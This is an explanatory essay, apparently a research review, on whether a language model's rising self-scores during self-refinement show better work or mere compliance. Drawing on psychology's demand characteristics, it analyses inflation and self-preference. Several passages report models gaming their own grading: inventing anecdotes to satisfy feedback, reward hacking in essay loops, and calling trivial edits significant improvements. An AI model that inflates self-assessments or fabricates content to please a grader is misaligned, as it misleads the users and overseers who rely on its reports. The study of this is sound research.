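# Do a language model's rising self-scores show better work or compliance with a request to improve?

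## What happens when a model scores, improves and rescores its own work

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives (the prompt). The same model can write, criticise and score an essay, so developers often run it in a loop in which it writes something, rates it, rewrites it and rates the new version. Researchers call this self-refinement, and the rating a model gives its own output is a self-score. The second self-score is usually higher than the first. The work may have improved, or the model may tend to report improvement when its prompt asks for it, whether or not the work got better.

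*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of the loop and reported gains on most of its seven tasks. The method uses one model with three prompts to write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it. It needs no extra training or human help.

### One loop, step by step

Take an invented case. A user wants a 500-word essay arguing that a town should keep its library open on Sundays.

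1. The task prompt gives the topic, the length and the intended reader, and the model writes a first essay.
2. A scoring prompt hands the essay back with a rubric and a scale, where 1 is a total failure and 10 is very strong work. The model returns a 6 and comments that the opening is vague and the argument thin.
3. A third prompt contains the essay, the comments and an instruction to improve the essay.
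4. The model writes a revision with a sharper opening and a new paragraph about parents who work on weekdays.
5. The scoring prompt runs again on the revision, and the model returns an 8.

The request in step 3 can be short. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) asks the model only to review its draft and "provide an improved, final version".

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran a loop much like the invented one, using college application essays and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both author and judge. The judge's prompt includes the line "I will improve my essay according to your feedback" and a request for suggestions even if the essay is already good. The author's prompt ends with "Make sure that you actually edit the essay instead of just copying it!"

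One of their GPT-4 runs starts from a human's essay of general advice about happiness, which scored 6 for depth. The first revision scored 7, and the feedback suggested adding personal anecdotes. The next version included a memory of a lonely college semester and a quotation from Seneca, neither of which was in the human's essay, and its depth score rose to 9. The following round added a best friend called Lisa, a lawyer, and every item on the rubric scored 10. The revisions did what the feedback asked for, but the scores don't show whether a personal essay gets better when a model makes up the writer's college years.

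### Choices that differ between studies

If the second scoring prompt for the library essay also contains the first draft, its score of 6 and the comments, the model can reach an 8 by checking off the comments, without judging the essay afresh. Studies differ a lot in how much of this history they give the model. In the loop of Madaan and colleagues, the feedback prompt contains only the task and the current draft, while the rewriting prompt contains every earlier draft and comment. Pan and colleagues varied the amount, giving the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds each. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the model only the output or feedback from the last round.

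Suppose the revision had scored a 5. Pan and colleagues would still have continued from it. Madaan and colleagues usually return the last draft, though for one task, inventing acronyms, they used numerical scores to choose among outputs. Xu and colleagues would have discarded the revision, since they accept one only if its self-score beats the previous version's. Under that rule, the scores of accepted versions can't fall, even if the typical revision is no better than what it replaces.

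The keep-the-best rule is harmless when the score comes from a reliable measurement. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, use it for programming tasks, where a test suite measures each new version of the code for correctness, running time and memory. Code that fails the tests gets a zero, and the model's own opinion of the code doesn't affect the score.

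It also matters who wrote the first draft. Madaan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had the model write it. Pan and colleagues started from human essays, so their first score is not a self-score, and the model rewrote the essays before rating them again. The second score may therefore reflect self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text like its own above equally good text from elsewhere. But scores can rise from either starting point. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which simulated peer review with language models as reviewers, the scores of papers that had failed in the first round rose after revision from 5.66 to 6.02 if humans had written them and from 5.79 to 6.09 if a model had.

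Some loops don't use self-scores. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise human-written abstracts for ten rounds. They measured how much the text changed each round and had a Gemini model, made by another company, rate a sample. They propose stopping once the edits become tiny, which shows that the text has settled but not that it is good.

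### Self-score and independent quality

Write S for the self-score. Write Q for independent quality: how good the output is by a measure the model does not control, such as a test, an answer key or human raters. Score inflation is the amount by which the self-score exceeds independent quality on the same scale:

inflation = S − Q

Xu and colleagues use almost the same definition but call the quantity self-bias. They subtract each output's true quality from the score the model is expected to give it, then average over outputs.

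The word "expected" matters because a single score is noisy. In a GPT-3.5 run that Pan and colleagues print, the third revision repeats the second word for word, although the prompt asked the model not to copy. But the judge's score for details dropped from 9 to 7, and its score for depth from 9 to 8. The dialogue in the prompt had grown by then, and the model samples its answers with some randomness, so either could explain the drop. S is best read as an average over repeated scorings, since a single rise from 6 to 8 on one essay is weak evidence of anything.

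Xu and colleagues scored translations from 0 (perfect) down to −25, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. They couldn't afford human ratings for every translation, so they used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. They converted BLEURT scores to the same scale by quantile mapping, which gives a translation at a given percentile of the BLEURT scores the human score at the same percentile.

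With Δ for the change from first version to revision, the rise in the self-score splits into two parts:

ΔS = ΔQ + Δ(S − Q)

The first part is improvement in the work, and the second is growth in inflation. For the library essay, ΔS is 2, and the table gives invented values of Q that all fit this change.

| Case | S | Q | Inflation | Real share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scorer, better essay | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 | 0 → 0 | all |
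| Generous scorer, better essay | 6 → 8 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 2 | all |
| Scorer turns generous, slightly better essay | 6 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 1 → 2 | half |
| Scorer turns generous, essay no better | 6 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 0 → 2 | none |
| Scorer starts harsh, essay no better | 6 → 8 | 8 → 8 | −2 → 0 | none |

The generous scorer in the second row overrates the essay both times but is right about the improvement, so evidence that models overrate themselves doesn't show that rising scores are meaningless. In the last row, the final score is exactly correct but the rise doesn't reflect any improvement, so an accurate final score doesn't show that the revision helped. The relevant comparison is between ΔS and ΔQ. A fixed offset between the two scales doesn't affect this comparison, but a difference in units does, so two points on a ten-point rubric can't be compared with two percentage points on an exam.

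Xu and colleagues give a real example that resembles the fourth row, on a larger scale. GPT-4 was translating a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. It wrote instead that four rats "have developed diabetes", and its two revisions kept the mistake while changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently". GPT-4 scored the three versions −11, −10 and 0 (a perfect score), while the human scores were −11, −12 and −11. Inflation therefore rose from 0 to 2 to 11, though the last version was no better than the first. This is one example, picked to illustrate a point, but it shows how far S and Q can diverge in two rounds.

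For questions with right answers, an average ΔQ has parts of its own. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts the wrong answers a revision repairs and the right answers it breaks. On 1,319 school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, repaired 381 answers and broke 44, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions the larger Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 and broke 159. If A is the share of answers that were right at the start, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of right answers broken, then:

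ΔQ = (1 − A) × r − A × h

A better first draft therefore has more correct answers that revision can break. If a model starts at 90% accuracy, fixes 40% of its errors and breaks only 5% of its correct answers, its accuracy falls to 89.5%.

### Blind and informed judges

One way to separate ΔQ from growing inflation is to control what the judge knows. A blind judge, human or model, rates a text without knowing whether it is an original or a revision. An informed judge has the revision history, or at least a note that the text is a revision.

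Pan and colleagues used two model judges. The "online" judge works inside the loop, with the earlier dialogue in its prompt. The "offline" judge is the same model with the same instructions, but its prompt contains one essay and no history. The researchers also recruited 23 human raters, assigned three to each essay, and made sure that nobody rated two versions of the same essay.

A judge can be given more or less information about a text's history. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) held the text fixed and changed only what the scoring prompt said about it. One version gave no history, another said that the text was a revision, and another also gave the attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was random and always below 4.0, the pass mark on their scale of 0 to 5. Since the text never changes, ΔQ is zero and any change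 in the ratings must come from the information in the prompt.

A blind judge can be another copy of the model that wrote the work. Anthropic sells a version of the loop for its Claude models, and *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for it, describes using a fresh copy of the writer model to grade each draft. The grader gets only the rubric and the finished work, not the writer's reasoning. If it prefers the revision, knowledge of the history can't be the reason, but self-preference still can, through biases that the two copies share.

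### Where the answer matters

In many of these systems, the self-score helps determine whether the model revises its work again. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same product, a verdict of "satisfied" ends the work and "needs revision" starts another round. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is twenty. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models grade their own questions, answers and critiques as pass or fail and revise the failures for up to five rounds. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for refining telescope proposals, stops after three rounds, or earlier if the score rises by less than a point and the text has barely changed.

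Nowicki and Bhat warn that the default failure is a grader that approves everything, which ends the loop early with the bad version still in place. *ATLAS* (2026) found that the feedback model often accepts the first draft, so that on most questions self-refinement ended after one round of feedback. Nowicki and Bhat recommend a rubric that requires evidence. In their worked example, a brief on electric-car charging, the grader sent a draft back because it cited a company's press release where the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. Successive drafts covered five, six and then all seven items, and a reader could check each gain against the sources.

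A model that rates every revision as an improvement has the opposite problem. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions and decide when to stop. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, discarded 3.6% of its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 71.6%. In one run, GPT-4o was still revising at version 101. It described version 50 as a significant improvement, though the edit had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels.

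The choice of which version to keep can also lower accuracy. When Zhang always kept Qwen2.5-7B's revised answers to the reading questions, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. Self-scores can also affect a model after the loop ends. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a method that attaches a model's own score, from 0 to 5, to its answer and trains the model on the pair. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes from dozens of papers that a refinement loop is only as good as its feedback.

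### Three explanations for the rise

Explanations for the move from 6 to 8 fall into three groups.

- Real gains: the model found faults in its draft and fixed them, so Q rose about as much as S.
- An implied request: a prompt that asks for an improvement and then for a new score makes it plain which answer is expected (psychologists call such cues demand characteristics), and the model gives that answer whether or not the text is better.
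- Artefacts of the loop: the procedure pushes the number up by itself, for instance by keeping only the drafts that happened to score well or by replacing other people's prose with the kind the model prefers.

All three can contribute to the two points in the same loop, in which case the useful question is how much each contributes.

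## The case that rising scores reflect real gains

The library essay's move from 6 to 8 reflects a real gain only if the model found faults in text it had just written, fixed them without doing equal damage elsewhere, and raised the score because of those fixes.

### Why a second pass could help

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time and can't go back to change what it has already written, so it has to settle on an essay's opening before it has written the argument. When it receives the finished essay in a new prompt, it can compare the opening with everything that follows.

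Some checks are also much easier than the task itself. Writing a sensible sentence that contains thirty given words is hard, but checking which words are missing is easy. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematical proofs. People can spot errors in a proof without a correct one to compare it with, and a proof is more likely to be valid if repeated searches find no errors.

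A second pass also lets the model do more reasoning. Huang and Yang (2025) point out in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning in one query, and that it almost always used them all on its first attempt at an olympiad problem. A request to review and improve the solution gave it another 32,768 tokens, which it could use to work on the weak steps.

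If a revision fixes a fault, its score should rise. Suppose the scorer takes two points off the library essay for the opening and two for the argument, which gives the 6. If the revision fixes the opening and adds no new faults, a scorer that applies the same standard has to give it an 8. Even a generous scorer that overrates both drafts would score the revision higher.

### Self-Refine

The best-known evidence comes from Madaan and colleagues, who ran their feedback loop for up to four rounds. Each prompt included worked examples of feedback that identified a particular fault and suggested a particular change. In one case, the model had written a program that used a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2. The rewrite used the formula, which is a real gain that anybody can check.

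The table gives results before and after refinement for three OpenAI models.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | share of comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | share of comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms for titles | share of comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
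| Readable code | % of variables with suitable names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Faster code | % of programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Sentences with 20–30 given words | % coverage | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School maths | % solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues summarize these results as an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the average mixes two kinds of number. For faster code and required words, the figures are scores on a fixed measure before and after refinement, so the difference is ΔQ. For the top three rows, a model judge compared the two versions, and the figures are the share of comparisons each version won. GPT-4's refined replies clearly beat its first drafts, 74.6% to 25.4%, but the 49-point margin doesn't measure how much better the replies were. By the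 paper's own confidence intervals, six of the seven gains were statistically significant for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and three for GPT-3.5.

In the sentiment task, the judge strongly preferred the revisions even though the sentiment, which was what the user had asked for, changed little. According to a standard sentiment classifier, GPT-3.5's first drafts already had the right sentiment in 100% of cases when the target was positive and 92% when it was negative. After refinement, the figure for negative targets was 93.6%. The judge was also instructed to reward exciting language, and the revisions had more of it.

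Human judgments, like the model's, favored the refined outputs. Madaan and colleagues compared refined and direct outputs themselves, blind, on 150 examples per task. They preferred the refined version by 75% to 21% for sentiment, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms; the rest were ties. In another test, they compared one refined ChatGPT output with four unrefined ones, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. The gain therefore probably doesn't come only from having more attempts.

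The content of the feedback mattered too. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller for making code faster (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8).

Mathematics is the exception, and it fits the theory fairly well. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, so there was usually no reported error to fix. The feedback model in *ATLAS* was similarly lenient. When Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to trigger revision only for wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points and GPT-4 gained 0.7. They also read 35 failed refinements of code and maths. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested a bad fix in 61%. In only 6%, the model applied a good suggestion incorrectly. At least for these tasks, judging the work was harder than revising it.

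The self-scores inside the loop are weaker evidence than the outcomes. The rewriting prompt for acronyms contains a worked example in which "CSCE" becomes "CSCLE" and the total score rises from 20 to 23 out of 25. The example describes CSCLE as "not a well-known acronym" but gives it 5 out of 5 for being well known. A model may learn from this example that scores go up after a revision.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, tested Self-Refine against their own method, using Google's PaLM 2 on requests for help. GPT-4 preferred the refined reply to the original by 43.8 percentage points over 128 cases. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences to score replies, also preferred the refined reply, but by only 8.9 points over 1,000 cases. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned towards long, detailed replies, which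 Self-Refine tends to produce even when the details are off topic. They also ran five rounds and rated the replies from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The original replies rated 921, the first revisions 1,001, and the later ones between 982 and 995, so ratings did not rise after the first round.

### Refining translations

Translation is a useful test because measures of quality can give conflicting results. In *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 revise its own translations of 200 test sentences in each of seven language directions, for up to four rounds. They gave it the source sentence and the current translation and asked for a better one. In a second version of the prompt, they called the current translation "bad", whatever its quality. Each round started a new conversation, so nothing in the conversation identified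 the translation as the model's own.

BLEU, a metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, fell in all seven translation directions under the plain prompt. From Chinese to English it fell from 25.6 to 20.3. COMET-QE, a learned model that estimates quality from the source and the translation without a reference, rose in six of the seven. Both can happen if the revisions changed the wording but kept the meaning. In one example, a teenager's "personal information was later determined" became "personal details could later be identified". This change lowers the BLEU score whenever the reference uses other words, but it doesn't make the translation worse.

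The COMET-QE gains could be partly luck, because Chen and colleagues reported whichever of up to four rounds scored highest on COMET-QE itself. But when they applied the same rule to a control in which GPT-3.5 paraphrased its translation without seeing the source, COMET-QE fell in six of seven translation directions. Picking the best of several rewordings therefore did not guarantee a higher score.

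The human ratings avoid this problem because they covered only first-round revisions, made with the prompt containing the word "bad". Native speakers compared 50 pairs in each of four translation directions and found the revisions more fluent than the first translations in all four. These raters didn't see the source text, so they couldn't judge accuracy. Bilingual raters judged overall quality, but only for translations between English and Chinese, and they also favoured the revisions. This is decent evidence that one round of revision made the translations read better with no visible loss of accuracy, but it doesn't cover the later rounds.

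### GPT-5.5 and the fifty abstracts

In the July 2026 study, Wu and colleagues ran a longer loop in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. They asked the model to make the writing clearer and more concise without changing the content, and to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as possible.

For each round, Wu and colleagues computed an edit distance: the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to the next, divided by the length of the longer version. When they set the model to choose its most probable next word each time, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. With the default amount of randomness, a simple curve fits the average edit distance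 well, where t is 0 for the first revision:

dₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

Apart from a small constant amount of fiddling, each round's edits were about 40% as large as the previous round's. An editor who fixes real faults until none are left would produce this pattern, but so would a model that converts every text to its favourite style and then stops. The instruction to leave good sentences alone also contributes to the decline.

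To find out whether the abstracts had improved, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

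For all ten abstracts, Gemini chose the tenth revision as the best version, and it found no loss of technical content. Using another company's model as the judge reduces the worry about self-preference.

However, style rose by 0.6 with the first revision and by another 0.9 over the next nine, even though the first revision made the largest edits and most texts barely changed after the second or third. Conciseness shows the same pattern more strongly, with gains of 0.3 and then 0.8. All ten final abstracts got full marks for clarity, conciseness and style, averaging 5.0 on a five-point scale. Small late edits could matter a great deal, for instance by cutting a repeated phrase, but these perfect scores look more like the result of a judge picking a winner and scoring it accordingly.

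Wu and colleagues print the revision prompt but not the judge's prompt, and they don't say whether they hid or shuffled the order of the versions. If Gemini saw them in order, it could have inferred that the last was meant to be the best. It probably identified the original, because "unnecessary change" is hard to rate without a text to compare against, and the original got the lowest possible score for change every time. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.5's revisions settle quickly, but its evidence on quality is a single model's ratings of ten abstracts.

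### Newer models and harder tests

Some of the largest independently measured gains are in mathematics, where Self-Refine had almost none. Huang and Yang's system has a model write a proof, improve it, check it step by step and correct it using a list of errors. During the check, the model must look for faults without fixing them. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without the system, the same models had scored between 21% and 38%, even when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena, an outside evaluator, then tried the Gemini version on a university competition, where it scored 94.5% against 57.7% for Gemini alone. The proofs got better by a standard that the model didn't control, but the comparison doesn't hold computing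 effort equal, so it can't show how much of the gain came from finding errors and how much from thinking for longer.

DeepSeekMath-V2 gives more direct evidence that self-scores can track quality. Shao and colleagues found that their model at first tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward that weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and an honest and accurate assessment of it at 0.24. After this training, proofs improved as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight, and the proofs the model scored highest were better than average. The same checker supplied the training reward and measured these gains, so the measure isn't fully independent. But human experts graded the final results of a larger search on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and gave them 118 out of 120. The best human score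 was 90. So a model's self-score can track real improvement, at least after the model has been trained to assess its work accurately.

Without such training, the results are often much weaker. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five rounds of self-refinement, pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. Law was a partial exception, with a gain of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1. The pass rule hides partial progress, because an essay that goes from meeting six criteria to eight fails both times.

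Lee and colleagues then showed the models the checklist, without saying how to meet it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B, which had stayed below 5%, rose to 48.2%. These models could repair their work once they knew what to look for, but they rarely worked that out alone. The library essay's scoring prompt includes a rubric. If that rubric lists what the user cares about, the loop is closer to the second experiment than to the first.

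Smaller studies also find gains. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), judge models from other families scored 72 research ideas without labels showing how each was produced. Refined ideas averaged 6.87 on a scale of 1 to 9, and unrefined ones 5.31. Without labels, the judges could not have raised scores just because an idea was called "revised", though they may share a bias toward detail. In *From Stages to States* (2026), models that handle both text and images revised their reasoning without an outside critic. One round of revision raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 points on a hard set of questions and by at most 0.5 on an easier one, and later rounds added little.

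A gain in quality doesn't have to come from fixing faults. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, studied pairs of models in which one revises the other's draft, and split the gain into three parts. Let a₁ be the first model's accuracy, a₂ the accuracy after the second model revises the draft, a₃ the second model's accuracy when it answers from scratch, and a₄ its accuracy when it revises an empty template. Then:

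a₂ − a₁ = (a₂ − a₄) + (a₄ − a₃) + (a₃ − a₁)

The terms on the right are the effects of the draft's content, the request to revise, and having the second model solve the problem itself. On hard multiple-choice science questions, one pair's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, but the second model scored 89.9% from scratch, so the draft contributed nothing. In programming, the request to revise an empty template raised accuracy by 26 and 43 points in the two pairs, and results were worse with a weak model's real draft than with the template.

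When one model fills both roles, the last term is zero on average, because the model is answering the same prompt twice. Any gain must then come from the draft or from the way the second prompt frames the task. The programming result suggests that framing can account for much of the gain. The program is better for the user either way, but the model's description of which faults it fixed may not explain the improvement.

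### What this view predicts

If the gains are real, the change in self-score (ΔS) should be close to the change in quality (ΔQ). A blind judge should prefer the revision by about as much as the self-score rose, and the model should still prefer it without seeing the labels or the history. A placebo revision, which is an unchanged text presented as improved, should keep its old score. Blind human ratings of refined essays and tests of whether models judge better than they write are directly relevant to whether the gains are real.

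The size of the rise should also depend on the task. It should be large where faults are easy to find, such as missing words or slow code, and small where the model finds no faults, as in Self-Refine's maths problems. Scores should level off when the text stops changing, so the late jump in style scores in the GPT-5.5 study is hard to explain on this view. If a revision breaks a correct answer or adds an error that the model can detect, the self-score should fall.

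## The case that rising scores answer an implied request

Psychologists have long known that people in experiments often guess what the researchers hope to show and then act in ways that confirm it. If models do something similar with implied requests, the library essay's score of 8 could be a response to the request to improve the essay.

### Orne's pointless tasks

Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To compare them, he needed a task that unhypnotized people would refuse or soon give up. Orne (1962) reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that he couldn't find one.

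In one attempt, each subject got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, and each sheet required 224 additions. The experimenter took away the subjects' watches and promised to return eventually. Subjects were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. Orne then had subjects pick up a card after finishing each sheet. Every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, yet they kept going for several hours. They later told him they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

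Orne also asked some acquaintances to do him a favour, and when they agreed, he asked for five push-ups. They typically replied "Why?" He asked others to take part in a short experiment, and when they agreed, he made the same request. They typically replied "Where?" These trials were very informal, with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate the compliance of experimental subjects but do not measure it.

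Orne's explanation was that volunteers value science and want the study to succeed. They try to be a "good subject", and many ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. A good subject who wants to confirm the hypothesis first has to guess it from the available clues. Orne called these clues demand characteristics, which he defined as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the experimenter's manner.

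The procedure can also be a cue. Orne wrote that if researchers give a test, then a treatment, then the test again, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected", especially when the test is obviously related to the treatment. The library loop has this design. The scoring prompt is the test, the request to improve the essay is the treatment, and the two are obviously related because the comments that guide the revision come from the same rubric as the scores.

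Orne concluded from long interviews that subjects mostly respond to these cues without being conscious of it, so he did not think they were simply lying. He also suspected that the most powerful cues are clear but not blatant. A subject who becomes fully aware of what the experimenter wants may try too hard to be honest, which can push the result the other way.

### A short history of the idea

Orne's argument cast doubt on a lot of published research, and some of the researchers reacted badly. Corneille and Lush describe several of the disputes in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*. Orne suggested that participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, may have seen through the deception and played along. Milgram responded by questioning whether Orne's concept was scientifically useful at all. In 1971,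 Page and Scheidt tried to repeat a well-known finding that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. They mostly failed, but did find the effect among participants who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to go along with it.

Interest then faded until 2012, when a team led by Doyen re-examined a claim that words about old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected.

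In 1972, Weber and Cook distinguished four roles that an experimental subject might play: the good subject, who tries to confirm the hypothesis; the negativistic subject, who tries to spoil it; the faithful subject, who follows the instructions and doesn't act on any suspicions; and the apprehensive subject, who mainly worries about being judged. A user who asks for a second score wants a faithful scorer, one that applies the rubric and ignores any hint about the answer. However, Christensen, in *Positive Self-Presentation*, reviewed the attempts to validate the roles and found no conclusive support for any of them. He proposed that subjects mostly want to look good.

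Corneille and Lush replace the roles with three questions.

- Awareness: has the subject guessed the hypothesis correctly, guessed wrongly, or formed no guess?
- Motivation: does the subject want to go along with the guess or resist it?
- Strategy: does the subject fake the response, deliberately imagine the experience, or produce it without realising?

A subject who guesses the hypothesis wrong may produce evidence against it while trying to help the experimenter, or evidence for it while trying to undermine the study.

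Through the last strategy, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control, demand can produce genuine experiences. In a 1966 study, Juhasz and Sarbin gave people distilled water and made them say whether it contained salt. In later interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. These people were probably sincere. Similarly, a reader who honestly sees improvement in an unchanged essay inflates its score as much as a reader who makes the number up.

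Asking people what they were thinking doesn't reliably reveal whether they knew a study's hypothesis. Corneille and Lush cite a study by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start. When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, none admitted to knowing it.

### How strong the effect is in people

Researchers often express the size of such effects as g, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for sample size:

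g ≈ (average with the cue − average without it) / standard deviation

If scores for library essays had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a g of 0.2 would be a difference of 0.3 points, and the rise from 6 to 8 would be a g of about 1.3.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied the cues. On average, the cues moved responses slightly towards the hypothesis (g = 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). An effect of this size means that a random person who got the cue would give a response more in line with the hypothesis than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect.

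The effects vary a lot around the average. The prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a quarter of them are below zero, meaning the cue backfired in those cases.

Some large online studies have found no evidence that telling participants the hypothesis changes their responses. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers were looking for. On average, this made no difference to the results. When they also paid people to give the expected answer, they detected a shift in some cases, but none when they pooled all the experiments. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter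 Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested 2,254 people on a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group. Participants who were told the hypothesis believed that it was what the study was testing, but they didn't behave any differently.

Other experiments have found substantial effects when researchers directly asked participants to change their behavior. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) reports seven experiments with about 19,000 participants. The researchers asked some participants, as a favor, to work, give or invest more than they normally would, and asked others to do less. The two groups differed by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. When the researchers only said which result they expected, the difference was about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Both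 ranges compare opposite cues, so the effect of a single cue is smaller.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because people seem to respond much more to a direct request than to a researcher's hypothesis, and a self-refinement loop contains a direct request. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that a respondent in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of the materials. Even a respondent who wants to help has to work out what the other group saw and which answer would produce the desired difference. A model with both essays and the first score in its prompt can comply much more easily, by giving any score above 6.

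Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four standard economics experiments with human participants by applying strong pressure in opposite directions to the two conditions. The pressure couldn't erase or reverse a real difference between conditions, but in the larger online samples it created false differences where the true difference was zero. If models respond as people do, a request to improve would rarely hide a large change in an essay's quality, but it could make an unchanged essay seem slightly better.

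### Why constant flattery isn't enough

de Quidt and colleagues also show which kind of demand can create a false change. In their example, a person would naturally give away $4 of $10 in either of two versions of a game. In one version, she thinks the experimenter wants generosity, so she gives $5. In the other, she thinks he wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter sees a $5 difference between the versions, and none of it is real. If she had felt the same pressure in both versions, it would have cancelled out.

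For self-scores, let D₁ and D₂ be the number of points that cues in the prompt add to the first and second scores. Leaving aside other sources of inflation:

ΔS = ΔQ + (D₂ − D₁)

A constant bonus cancels out, as it did for the generous scorer earlier, so the pressure has to change between the two scorings.

The second prompt might raise the score by describing the essay as improved, and the first might lower it by asking for faults, as the judge's prompt did in the study by Pan and colleagues. Suppose the library essay deserves a 7 both times. A scorer looking for faults gives it a 6, then an 8 after being told that somebody has fixed them. Then D₁ is −1, D₂ is +1, and the score has risen two points even though the essay is no better.

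### Why a model might do this

Developers train chat models partly by having people compare replies and making the kind they prefer more likely. A reply that takes a request too literally will usually lose. Corneille and Lush compare Orne's test-treatment-test example to somebody at dinner asking "Can you hand me the pepper?" A sensible listener passes the pepper instead of answering yes. Preference training rewards a model for the same skill, inferring what a user wants from hints in the prompt.

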